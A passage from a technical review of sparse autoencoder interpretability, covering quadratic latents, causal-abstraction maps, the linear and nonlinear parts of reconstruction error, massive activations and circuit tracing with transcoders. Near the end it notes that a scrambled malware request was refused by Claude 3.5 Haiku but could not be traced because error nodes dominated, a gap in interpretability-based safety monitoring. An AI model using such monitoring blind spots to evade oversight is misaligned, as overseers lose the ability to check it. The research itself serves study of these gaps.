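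The team projected activations onto each latent's three main directions to see what it represents. In one latent's projection, "drug" lies between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another latent responds to references to the United States, and the tokens of "U.S." form separate small clusters. In a small random sample, some latents were mostly linear and others formed clusters. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates in the earlier model and found nonlinear structure in roughly half, including an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year.

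Individual latents varied considerably between training runs. When Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, the latents agreed by 15–50% under the best one-to-one matching. But the subspaces spanned by all the latents agreed by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. The team therefore suggests asking which decomposition is easiest to interpret, rather than which is the true one.

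The 90% agreement about the whole subspace shows that training is consistent, but it is weak evidence that quadratic latents are the right units. The encoder and decoder are both linear in the table of products, so without a sparsity penalty or limits on the matrices, the best such autoencoder would span the same subspace as principal component analysis, which depends only on the data.

Nobody appears to have tested whether Qwen uses these shapes. Dooms and colleagues say the most fruitful next step is ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and measuring the effect on the model.

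### Matching any network to any algorithm

Even a successful intervention proves little if the method used to find the variable is too flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies this problem for causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm stores the starting day and then adds an interval. Researchers look for an invertible map φ from activations to new coordinates, one group of which holds the starting day. They swap this group between two prompts, convert the result back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

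Researchers usually require φ to be a rotation of the axes (possibly with a reflection), so each variable must occupy a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that they can form a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
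- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a kind of lookup table. There are more real numbers than inputs, so φ can give each activation its own identifying number and write that number in every coordinate. Suppose "two days from Monday" becomes (0.1, 0.1) and "three days from Friday" becomes (0.2, 0.2). If the first coordinate should hold the starting day, swapping it into the Monday prompt gives (0.2, 0.1). No prompt produces this pair, so φ can convert it back into any unused activation. The algorithm now has Friday as its starting day and two as its interval, so φ converts the pair into an activation that makes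 the network output "Sunday". The swap succeeds even if the network never stored the starting day separately.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The assumption about outputs can fail because some networks can't produce every token, though earlier work found that language models usually can.

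A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it, so the team also trained maps of different complexity. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, every model matched the algorithm perfectly before the model had been trained. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters could also be matched to it, though less accurately, and neither had learned the task. The map must have supplied much of the computation.

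A rotation came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and the rotation's score roughly followed the model's ability during training. This suggests that the rotation was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, though, so it may also have learned part of the task itself.

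The nonlinear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names absent from training. Testing on new values of a variable can therefore expose a map that has memorised its answers. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and the team knows of no principled way to do this. The same problem arose with nonlinear probes, and researchers never settled it.

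### How much a quadratic form can fit

Dooms and colleagues cite this work as a reason to choose polynomials, because unlimited flexibility would defeat interpretation. A quadratic form has a fixed number of coefficients, so it can't assign arbitrary values to an unlimited list of activations. Anyone can also read its rank and directions from the matrix without running the model.

However, limiting the polynomial's degree is a weak restriction in high dimensions. For an activation with 1,024 numbers, a linear latent has 1,024 weights, while an unrestricted quadratic form has 524,800. The quadratic form could take any chosen values on more than half a million activations, as long as their tables of products are linearly independent. A form of rank 5 has only about 5,100 free parameters. Most of the restriction comes from limiting the rank, but the version without that limit reconstructed Qwen's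 activations best.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to bilinear autoencoders, because they train without a proposed algorithm. A researcher could still search thousands of latents for one that fits a favoured explanation, or find shapes that any network would produce. In one check, Dooms and Gauderis found that their autoencoders, with up to 64 times as many latents as dimensions, had a lower error than is possible on random inputs, so they were finding real structure in the activations. Training the same autoencoders on a Qwen model with random weights would help show how much of that structure comes from learning.

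Other researchers have sought a compromise between linear and unrestricted maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate variables in language models, describes one entry that added an MLP to the linear map and another that used only a tanh function, which is less flexible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly and uses in its computation. The latents found in Qwen don't change this, since they haven't been tested causally and a plane of activations is still a linear subspace.

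*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features to imitate a proposed variable. In its experiments, linear maps more flexible than rotations were more likely to produce spurious pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations failed to find meaningful representations on tasks that needed the extra flexibility.

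## How much of the activation the dictionary leaves unexplained

Curved features, thresholds that miss weak features, and interaction terms can all make a reconstruction less accurate. The total error is easy to measure, but it is harder to tell how much of it a larger dictionary would remove and how much comes from something that a sparse sum of directions can't represent. Researchers often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", but Shi and colleagues warn that researchers use this name for several quantities that can't be compared. One of these, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), was at most 35% for Anthropic's autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet at each of three dictionary sizes.

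### An error that levels off

Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on activations from GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their normalised error. The formula depends on the number of latents n and the number of active latents k. With k = 32, it becomes

error ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

The first term is a power law that falls by about 11% each time n doubles. The second term is 0.20 however many latents there are. The first term is 0.22 with 131,072 latents and 0.10 with 16 million, so at the larger size the second term makes up two thirds of the remaining error. Quadrupling the number of active latents to 128 lowers the second term only to 0.18.

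The formula fitted substantially worse without a constant, though Gao and colleagues had not expected to need one, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation. The constant therefore describes the error of the dictionaries they trained, and doesn't prove that any of that error is permanent.

Their explanation is that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on the least structured components falls very slowly. To test the extreme case, they trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise. The error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the number of latents, compared with about n^(−0.26) for GPT-2 small, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Halving the error would take about 14 times as many latents at the GPT-2 rate and over 30 million times as many at the noise rate, so the error on a noisy component would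 look constant over any practical range of dictionary sizes.

A curved feature can produce this pattern too. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, almost the same as for noise. We therefore can't tell from a slow decline whether the part the dictionary reconstructs poorly is noise or a curved feature.

### Predicting the error from the activation

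In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues examined the error vectors directly. They fitted a matrix B that predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x as accurately as possible. This splits every activation into three parts (leaving out a constant):

x = x̂ + Bx + n

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, Bx is the linear error, and n is the nonlinear error, which no linear map of the activation can predict. The nonlinear FVU is the variance of n divided by the variance of x.

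A feature missing from the dictionary shows why this split might be useful. Suppose a network stores French text along (1, 0) and legal text along (0, 1), but the dictionary has an atom only for French. A French contract with strengths 3 and 2 has the activation (3, 2) and the reconstruction (3, 0), so the error is (0, 2). A matrix that sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second predicts the error exactly for every text. All of the error is therefore linear, and adding the missing atom would remove it.

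The team used 329 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, taken from Gemma Scope and a similar open collection, Llama Scope. The activations came from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens, minus roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which the team discarded because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. Of the remaining 247,000 activations, the team used 150,000 to fit each matrix and the rest to test it.

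The share of the error's variance that each prediction explained (its R²) ranged from 15% to 72%, depending on the autoencoder, and was typically about half. R² was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0.

Shrinkage could also produce a linear error. If every reconstruction were the activation x scaled down by 10%, the error would be 0.1x, a linear function of x. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But shrinkage alone would make the predicted error point in the same direction as the activation. The cosine between them was only about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees, so the matrix was also predicting error that shrinkage doesn't explain.

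### What a wider dictionary removes

In the middle layers (layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B), the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed, so nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the linear error. For example, if the total FVU fell from 0.30 to 0.20 while the nonlinear part stayed at 0.12, the linear share of the error would fall from 60% to 40%. R² can therefore decline with width even though the nonlinear error isn't growing.

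The same pattern held for individual tokens. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed badly were mostly those that smaller ones did too, so Engels and colleagues could predict much of the variation in a large autoencoder's squared error by multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error by a constant. When they split the error on each token into a linear and a nonlinear part, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same.

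For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, the extrapolated curve for total error levels off above the line for nonlinear error as the dictionary grows. If both trends continue, even an enormous dictionary will leave some linear error as well as the nonlinear error. Linear error may therefore have sources other than atoms missing from the dictionary.

In layers 5 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, however, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope has few autoencoders for these layers, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but the decline is a reason not to assume that nonlinear error generally stays constant as dictionaries grow. In the middle layers, the nonlinear FVU also fell when more latents could be active.

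### Predicting the length of the error

A second regression predicts only the squared length of the error, using the dot product a·x, where a is a single probe vector. Engels and colleagues report an R² of 70–95% for this regression. In their results by layer, R² is lower in the first few layers and drops steeply in the last few.

A linear probe can predict an activation's squared length, even though squaring is not linear. Suppose one feature adds either nothing or (2, 0) to an activation, and another adds either nothing or (0, 3). The four possible activations have squared lengths of 0, 4, 9 and 13. The probe a = (2, 3) gives exactly these numbers, because each feature is either absent or at a fixed strength, and multiplying by that strength gives the same result as squaring. If a feature's strength instead takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the best linear prediction still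 explains 94% of the variance in its square. For Gaussian noise centred on zero, a linear probe explains none of the variance in squared length, because x and −x are equally likely and have the same length.

A high score therefore suggests a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular features. The activation's squared length was almost perfectly predictable, which the team considered reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. The linear error scored higher than the nonlinear error, so they inferred that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error.

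Passing the test doesn't rule out curved features, though. The cone of weekday activations would pass, because its intensity direction predicts the length for every day. A circle centred on the origin would fail, because opposite points have the same length but the probe gives them opposite values.

The team also checked whether something simpler could explain the result. In most layers, token identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation and the model's prediction loss were all much worse predictors than the full activation, though token identity was a better predictor in the first few layers.

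### Can another dictionary learn the error?

If the linear error consists of features the dictionary has missed, a new autoencoder should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues started with an autoencoder from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B that had about 16,000 latents, an L0 of about 60, and linear and nonlinear errors of about equal size. They trained one new autoencoder on each error, using about 100 million tokens.

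The new autoencoder had an FVU of 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. The latents for the linear error were also slightly easier to explain, scoring about five percentage points higher on a test of automatic explanations by Llama 3.1 70B.

These differences are in the expected direction but small. An autoencoder still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, only five percentage points less than for the linear error. This suggests that the two parts differ in degree, and gives little support to the idea that one consists of directions and the other of something entirely different. Both parts also increased the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

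### Better encoding and earlier layers

Some of the nonlinear error might come from the encoder's one-step computation, which leaves an amortisation gap. Lewis Smith had proposed replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and adjusts all the chosen coefficients after each addition. Engels and colleagues applied this method to the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear FVU.

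The encoder may still contribute to the unexplained part, because the experiment couldn't remove every kind of encoding error. For each activation, gradient pursuit had to use exactly as many latents as the original encoder, so it could include a weak feature the encoder had missed only by leaving out something else. It also had to use atoms trained together with the original encoder. In experiments with known features, better inference helped little with such dictionaries.

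The team had more success predicting the error from other parts of the network. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and the team used an autoencoder reconstruction of each to predict the error at that layer. Each reconstruction predicted between 4% and 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the variance in the total error. At least some of the nonlinear error is therefore related to structure that other dictionaries detect.

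The reconstruction x̂ predicted far more, about half of the variance of the nonlinear error n. But n equals x − Bx − x̂, which includes x̂ itself, so some correlation between them is inevitable. Engels and colleagues caution that this figure may be misleading.

### Linear features can produce nonlinear error

"Nonlinear error" describes how the error depends on the activation. It doesn't imply that the network stores nonlinear features, because even a single feature stored along a single direction can produce nonlinear error.

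Suppose the feature's strength s takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The dictionary has exactly the right atom, but its latent drops strengths below 0.5 and copies the rest. The error e is then equal to s below 0.5 and zero above it. It rises steadily, drops to zero at the threshold and stays there, so no straight line fits it well. The best one is 0.25 − 0.25s. To find its R², we need three numbers:

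variance of s = 1/12

variance of e = 1/24 − (1/8)² = 5/192

covariance of s and e = 1/24 − (1/2)(1/8) = −1/48

R² = (−1/48)² / (1/12 × 5/192) = 1/5

The linear map explains 20% of the error's variance, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear, even though the data are perfectly linear and the dictionary isn't missing anything. If the feature is present on only 1% of inputs, which is more realistic, the map explains only about 12% of the variance.

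Engels and colleagues reach a similar interpretation in an appendix. They model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which might be noise or some nonlinear representation. The autoencoder's error then has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, the dense component, and mistakes on features it has learned. In the threshold example, all of the error comes from such mistakes.

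They needed activations with known features to test how their regression would classify these sources. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sparse sum of known atoms, so they used reconstructions as artificial activations. They then hid some of the atoms and added Gaussian noise, either to the artificial activations to imitate a dense component, or to the new reconstructions to imitate the autoencoder's mistakes.

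Noise added to the reconstructions appeared mainly as nonlinear error, and their estimate of the mistakes had a correlation of 0.90 with the amount added. Noise added to the activations appeared mainly as linear error that remained even with a large dictionary, and their estimate of this error had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount added. The second result makes sense because this noise is part of x, so a linear map of x can pick it out if it lies apart from the learned features. They concluded that the nonlinear error probably consists mostly of the autoencoder's own mistakes.

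### When missing features overlap with learned ones

The regression worked less well on another set of artificial data, which Engels and colleagues made by summing features with random directions. They used 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. To imitate a smaller dictionary, they left some features out of the sum. Every remaining feature had exactly the right direction and strength, and there was no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero if it measured only the autoencoder's mistakes. Instead, it rose and then fell as they removed more features.

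Interference can explain this. Suppose the directions fill the space evenly, and the missing features account for a share q of the variance. The learned and missing features are then mixed together in every direction, so the best linear prediction is simply that a share q of the activation is missing. This prediction has an R² of q, and the nonlinear FVU is

q(1 − q)

The nonlinear FVU is zero if the dictionary has every feature or none, and highest when half of the variance is missing, so it shows the same rise and fall. If 20% of the variance is missing, the nonlinear FVU is 0.16, so 80% of the error counts as nonlinear even though all of it comes from linear features that the dictionary has not learned.

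In this extreme case, the nonlinear FVU would fall as a good dictionary grew, but it stayed constant in Gemma's middle layers. The regression also behaved as expected on data made from Gemma Scope's own atoms. Interference is therefore probably weaker in real activations than among random directions, though it might contribute to the decline in nonlinear FVU seen in some layers.

The table compares several simple cases using the same regression. The last case uses the earlier result for a circle covered by eight evenly spaced atoms.

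| What the activation contains | What the autoencoder does | Linear share of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Two features along perpendicular directions | Has no atom for one of them | 100% |
| A feature and a circle in a perpendicular plane | Has no atoms for the circle | 100% |
| A feature and noise perpendicular to it | Reconstructs only the feature | 100% |
| Two rare features stored as +1 and −1 in one dimension | Has no atom for one of them | about 50% |
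| One feature with strengths from 0 to 1 | Drops strengths below 0.5 | 20% |
| A circle | Uses the nearest of eight atoms | 5% |

A circle can therefore produce either linear or nonlinear error. If the dictionary misses the circle completely, the whole error is the activation's projection onto the circle's plane, which is a linear function of the activation. If the dictionary covers the circle with local atoms, the error is smaller but almost entirely nonlinear. So neither the linear nor the nonlinear part of the error directly measures how many of the network's features are curved.

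### How to tell the causes apart

Allowing more latents to be active should reduce the error from dropped features. The nonlinear FVU in Gemma did fall as L0 rose, but it would also be expected to fall if some features lay on a circle, because two atoms reconstruct a point on a circle better than one. A more specific test would compare the error with the atoms of latents that narrowly missed their thresholds. If the encoder is dropping weak features, the error should point along those atoms, and adding them back should remove much of it.

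To test for curved features, researchers could vary one concept in small steps, as Bhalla and colleagues did with temperatures. If local atoms cover a curve, the error should be small near each atom and larger between atoms. Replacing single atoms with blocks should also remove this error, even when both dictionaries use the same number of bits to specify the active latents. Without that control, a block with several coefficients could reduce the error simply by carrying more information.

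Noise is harder to identify because it looks the same as structure that nobody has found yet. One approach is to see whether anything else predicts the error, such as activations in a neighbouring layer or on a paraphrase of the text. The part that Engels and colleagues predicted from other components can't be independent noise added at layer 20. The rest might be noise or might depend on structure that the other autoencoders also missed.

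Researchers could test whether interference contributes to the nonlinear error by using data with known features. They could keep the features and their strengths fixed, place them in spaces with more or fewer dimensions, and measure how the error changes. If interference contributes, the error should shrink as the features become easier to separate. Researchers could also use an autoencoder's reconstructions as a baseline, since these are sparse sums by construction. If running them through the same autoencoder again produces nearly as much nonlinear error as real activations do, researchers have little need to suppose that the network stores anything nonlinearly.

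Training problems could add to all of these. Shi and colleagues point out that dead latents make a dictionary smaller than it appears. A high error might therefore come from poor training, even if a better-trained autoencoder of the same size could represent the activations well.

### Autoencoders for narrower text

The measurements above use models and autoencoders from 2024. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the split with newer autoencoders trained only on clinical text, though it still uses Gemma 2 9B, and compares them with Gemma Scope's general-purpose ones. The clinical autoencoders had a smaller total error, linear maps predicted less of it, and its length was also less predictable.

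The paper interprets the result to mean that a dictionary for a single field can learn more of that field's linear features, so what remains is mostly nonlinear. This fits the missing-feature account of linear error. The nonlinear share is therefore a poor measure of a dictionary's quality, since it can rise because the dictionary has improved. The result doesn't establish that the remainder is hard for any dictionary to represent, because dropped features and overlap would also be part of it.

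*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports residuals for the newer Gemma 3 models on image captions, without making the split. With a dictionary of 8,192 latents, the residual for the 1-billion-parameter model was 0.28 when 32 latents were active, 0.23 with 64 and 0.20 with 128. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it was 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22. The paper treats these values as small enough to justify assuming that the representations are sparse. But the residual was still at least 0.20 at every setting, and quadrupling the active latents removed only about a quarter of it.

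### When one direction hides the error

Comparing newer autoencoders by total FVU can be misleading, as Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many language models have massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. These values can place most of an activation's variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction accurately gets a low FVU, even if it reconstructs everything else badly.

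Let w be the share of variance along the dominant direction. Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies outside it, and

FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

If the dominant direction accounts for 90% of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it fully, a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.03 means that 30% of the remaining variance is unexplained. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

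Delisle and Tan then checked collections that other groups had released. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 collection, the FVU outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total FVU. In Qwen Scope, from 2026, it was typically 99 times the total on unfiltered activations. The Qwen Scope developers had excluded activations of extreme length from training. When Delisle and Tan removed about 0.8% of the activations in a similar way, the ratio fell to about 1.03. The size of the correction therefore depends heavily on which tokens the evaluation includes.

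The older results hold up well under this check. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the collections that Engels and colleagues used, the typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05. Discarding early tokens also helps. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction held 97% of the variance with the first token included and 3% without it. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before measuring its error, so a few very long activations could not dominate the average. Their constant is therefore unlikely to come from massive activations.

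Across the models that Delisle and Tan tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They also trained autoencoders with the dominant direction removed from the input and added back to the output. This reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models.

The autoencoders had only four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and they trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Larger dictionaries would probably explain more, so these percentages don't estimate the least error a dictionary could leave. Delisle and Tan also didn't split the remaining error into linear and nonlinear parts, so their results can't show how much of it comes from missing features.

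## How much of the model's computation depends on what is left out

FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but the rest of the network may weight directions differently. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and later layers read only the second. An autoencoder that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and always returns the average of the second has an FVU of 1/101, or about 1%, but it removes all the information that later layers use. An autoencoder that perfectly reconstructs only the second coordinate has an FVU of about 99% but leaves the model's output unchanged. Researchers therefore test how much an error matters by putting the reconstruction back into the network and seeing what changes.

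*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small models, reports that variance explained rose with scale while the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well. This was in the middle of the residual stream, with the number of active latents fixed. Variance explained rose because the variance of the activations grew. The log presents this as a reason to test autoencoders on behaviour, and says it is not evidence of a hard limit on interpretability.

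### Lost compute

Gao and colleagues reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the cross-entropy, but gave a loss matching that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. These results are compatible because prediction loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In an invented example, the intact model has a loss of 1.8, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2.0, and zeroing the activation raises the loss to 12. A reconstruction that raises the loss to 2.0 cancels the benefit of the tenfold increase in compute, yet still recovers (12 − 2)/(12 − 1.8), or 98%, of the cross-entropy.

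The figure of a tenth expresses an average loss in different units, so it doesn't mean that the reconstruction discards 90% of GPT-4's computation. GPT-4 with a damaged activation may fail on quite different texts from a smaller model with the same loss. Gao and colleagues also replaced the activation at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, so the result doesn't show how errors would build up across several replaced layers.

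When the team changed only the size of the dictionary and kept the number of active latents fixed, the added loss followed a power law in the squared error. But squared error alone does not determine the added loss. At the same squared error, TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 small added less loss than other types. The relation also did not hold when the team changed k after training.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

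The loss on a token depends only on the probability of the word that actually follows, so it can miss a change in the prediction. Suppose the next word is "Paris", and the model gives probabilities of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "London" and 0.1 to "Rome". If the reconstruction swaps the last two, the loss on this token stays the same. The KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

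Here P(w) is the intact model's probability for word w, and Q(w) is the probability after the substitution. In the example, the divergence is 0.4 log 4 − 0.1 log 4, or about 0.42.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used this measure to test whether an autoencoder's errors are worse than their size suggests. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. For autoencoders trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap. Errors compounding across the text didn't explain it either, since the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. These results suggested that autoencoders make systematic errors,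 and that reducing the squared error might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

Random points may be too easy a comparison. A random error in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional space is, on average, spread evenly over all the dimensions. If later layers responded strongly to only 50 of them, about 6.5% of the error's squared length would fall there on average. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder's errors probably do too.

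Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore looked for a fairer baseline. Earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel had moved an activation x towards another activation x₁, in the direction x₁ − x. This also subtracts part of x, which weakens every feature in it, and Lee and Heimersheim found that such moves change the output more than moves in directions that don't involve x. They instead used the direction x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are both activations other than x. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a combination of feature directions, though some have negative strengths.

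x₁ and x₂ came either from real activations or from random vectors with the same mean and covariance. In layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions had nearly the same KL divergence as the new baseline. In other layers, their KL divergence was generally closer to the new baseline's than to the old one's, but the gap varied considerably. Engels and colleagues write that the effect disappears with such a baseline, which fits layer 6 but is too strong for the network as a whole.

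The errors look ordinary against the fairer baseline, but that doesn't make them harmless. If an error does as much damage as an equally long difference between two activations, then the part that the autoencoder leaves out matters to the model about as much, for its length, as the rest of the activation, and is unlikely to be noise that later layers ignore. The test shows little more than that, because real activations and random vectors with the same covariance gave almost identical results. It is sensitive to the directions in which activations vary, but hardly at all to which features they contain.

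Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end autoencoders, which train on the KL divergence instead of the squared error. Their reconstruction errors are generally large but have small effects on the output. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the error direction of such an autoencoder, the output changed little until the move reached a length of about 50, and then changed rapidly. Two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. A large error can therefore have little effect on the output if it points in the right direction. But a reconstruction could also preserve the output by making later layers compute it differently, so one variant also penalises errors in later layers' activations.

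### The damage from each part of the error

Engels and colleagues applied the substitution test separately to two parts of the error in autoencoders for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The linear error is the part that a linear map of the activation can predict, and the nonlinear error is the rest. They put the reconstruction into the model, added back one part of the error, and measured how much of the increase in loss this removed. For example, if the reconstruction alone raises the loss by 0.10, and the reconstruction plus the linear error raises it by 0.06, restoring the linear error has removed 40% of the increase.

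The linear and nonlinear errors each did roughly as much damage as their size would suggest, though the linear error may have done slightly more. We would expect this if the model were about equally sensitive to both. For small errors, the KL divergence grows roughly as the squared length of the error, weighted by the model's sensitivity to its direction. The two errors are uncorrelated because the regression has already removed everything a linear map can predict, so their average squared lengths add up to that of the whole error. With equal sensitivity, each error's share of the damage therefore equals its share of the squared length.

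The added loss shows that the nonlinear error contains information that Gemma uses. But linear features can cause nonlinear error too, so the added loss doesn't measure the effect of leaving out curved features or interaction terms. The test also covers only one layer of one model.

### Replacing every MLP

A substitution at one layer can show that an activation's information survives, but not how the network uses it. To explain the computation, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of features and the connections through which they produce an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built circuits from transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its latents therefore stand in for the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder's latents only describe an activation.

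In their cross-layer version, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With a^j for the values of the latents at layer j, the prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = W^(1→ℓ)a^1 + W^(2→ℓ)a^2 + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ)a^ℓ

This is still a sum of fixed atoms, each scaled by a single number, so it makes the same assumptions about addition and one-dimensional features as an ordinary decoder. All the nonlinearity is in the encoder's thresholds.

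The team replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with these predictions and left the attention layers unchanged. With 10 million latents, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. To leave out trivial tokens, the team chose only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Including the trivial tokens would probably have raised the match rate.

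Errors compound in this test because each layer's transcoder receives activations altered by earlier replacements, and it never trained on such inputs. The model has 17 MLPs, so if each replacement independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it about half the time. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% with 88 latents active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, it was 21.7% with 30 million latents and 235 active per token. The match rate rose with the number of latents, so missing atoms account for at least some of the failures, but it is unknown how many would remain with an ideal dictionary.

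### Error nodes

Because the full replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with a corrected version, called a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that this version adjusts each reconstruction by its error, which preserves the original MLP outputs. Its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly, but only because it includes the errors.

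The team then draws a graph of the influences on the output. The nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the errors. The team also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token position receives from the others, so that a latent's value before its threshold is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents for their first letters to the output "DAG".

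An error node influences later nodes but has no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't explain its value. (Samuel Marks and colleagues had used such nodes in 2024 for circuits made from sparse autoencoders.) The share of influence that starts at error nodes is the closest this work comes to measuring how much computation the dictionary leaves out.

Ameisen and colleagues report two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one latent and 20% from an error node, and that latent receives 80% of its own input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, since 80% of each node's input doesn't come from errors. The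 replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In one example graph made with a cross-layer transcoder, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61, so about 39% of the influence on the output began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness on the same prompt was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. The drop is probably due to longer paths, since each extra step is another chance for influence to come from an error. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If 80% of the influence at each step came from non-error nodes, a path of 2.3 steps would give a replacement score of about 0.60. The share attributed to errors therefore depends on path length as well as the transcoder's accuracy. Both scores also use the absolute size of each influence, so two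 large contributions that cancel still count.

An average can hide prompts on which error nodes account for nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder's training data contained few such texts. This weakness matters for safety monitoring because people trying to evade safeguards often write unusual prompts.

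### Computation that never enters the graph

Freezing the attention patterns removes a whole class of computation from these scores. A layer decides how much one token attends to another by multiplying their activations together. If the activations are sums of features, with strengths f_i at one token and g_j at the other, the attention score is

Σ f_i g_j m_ij

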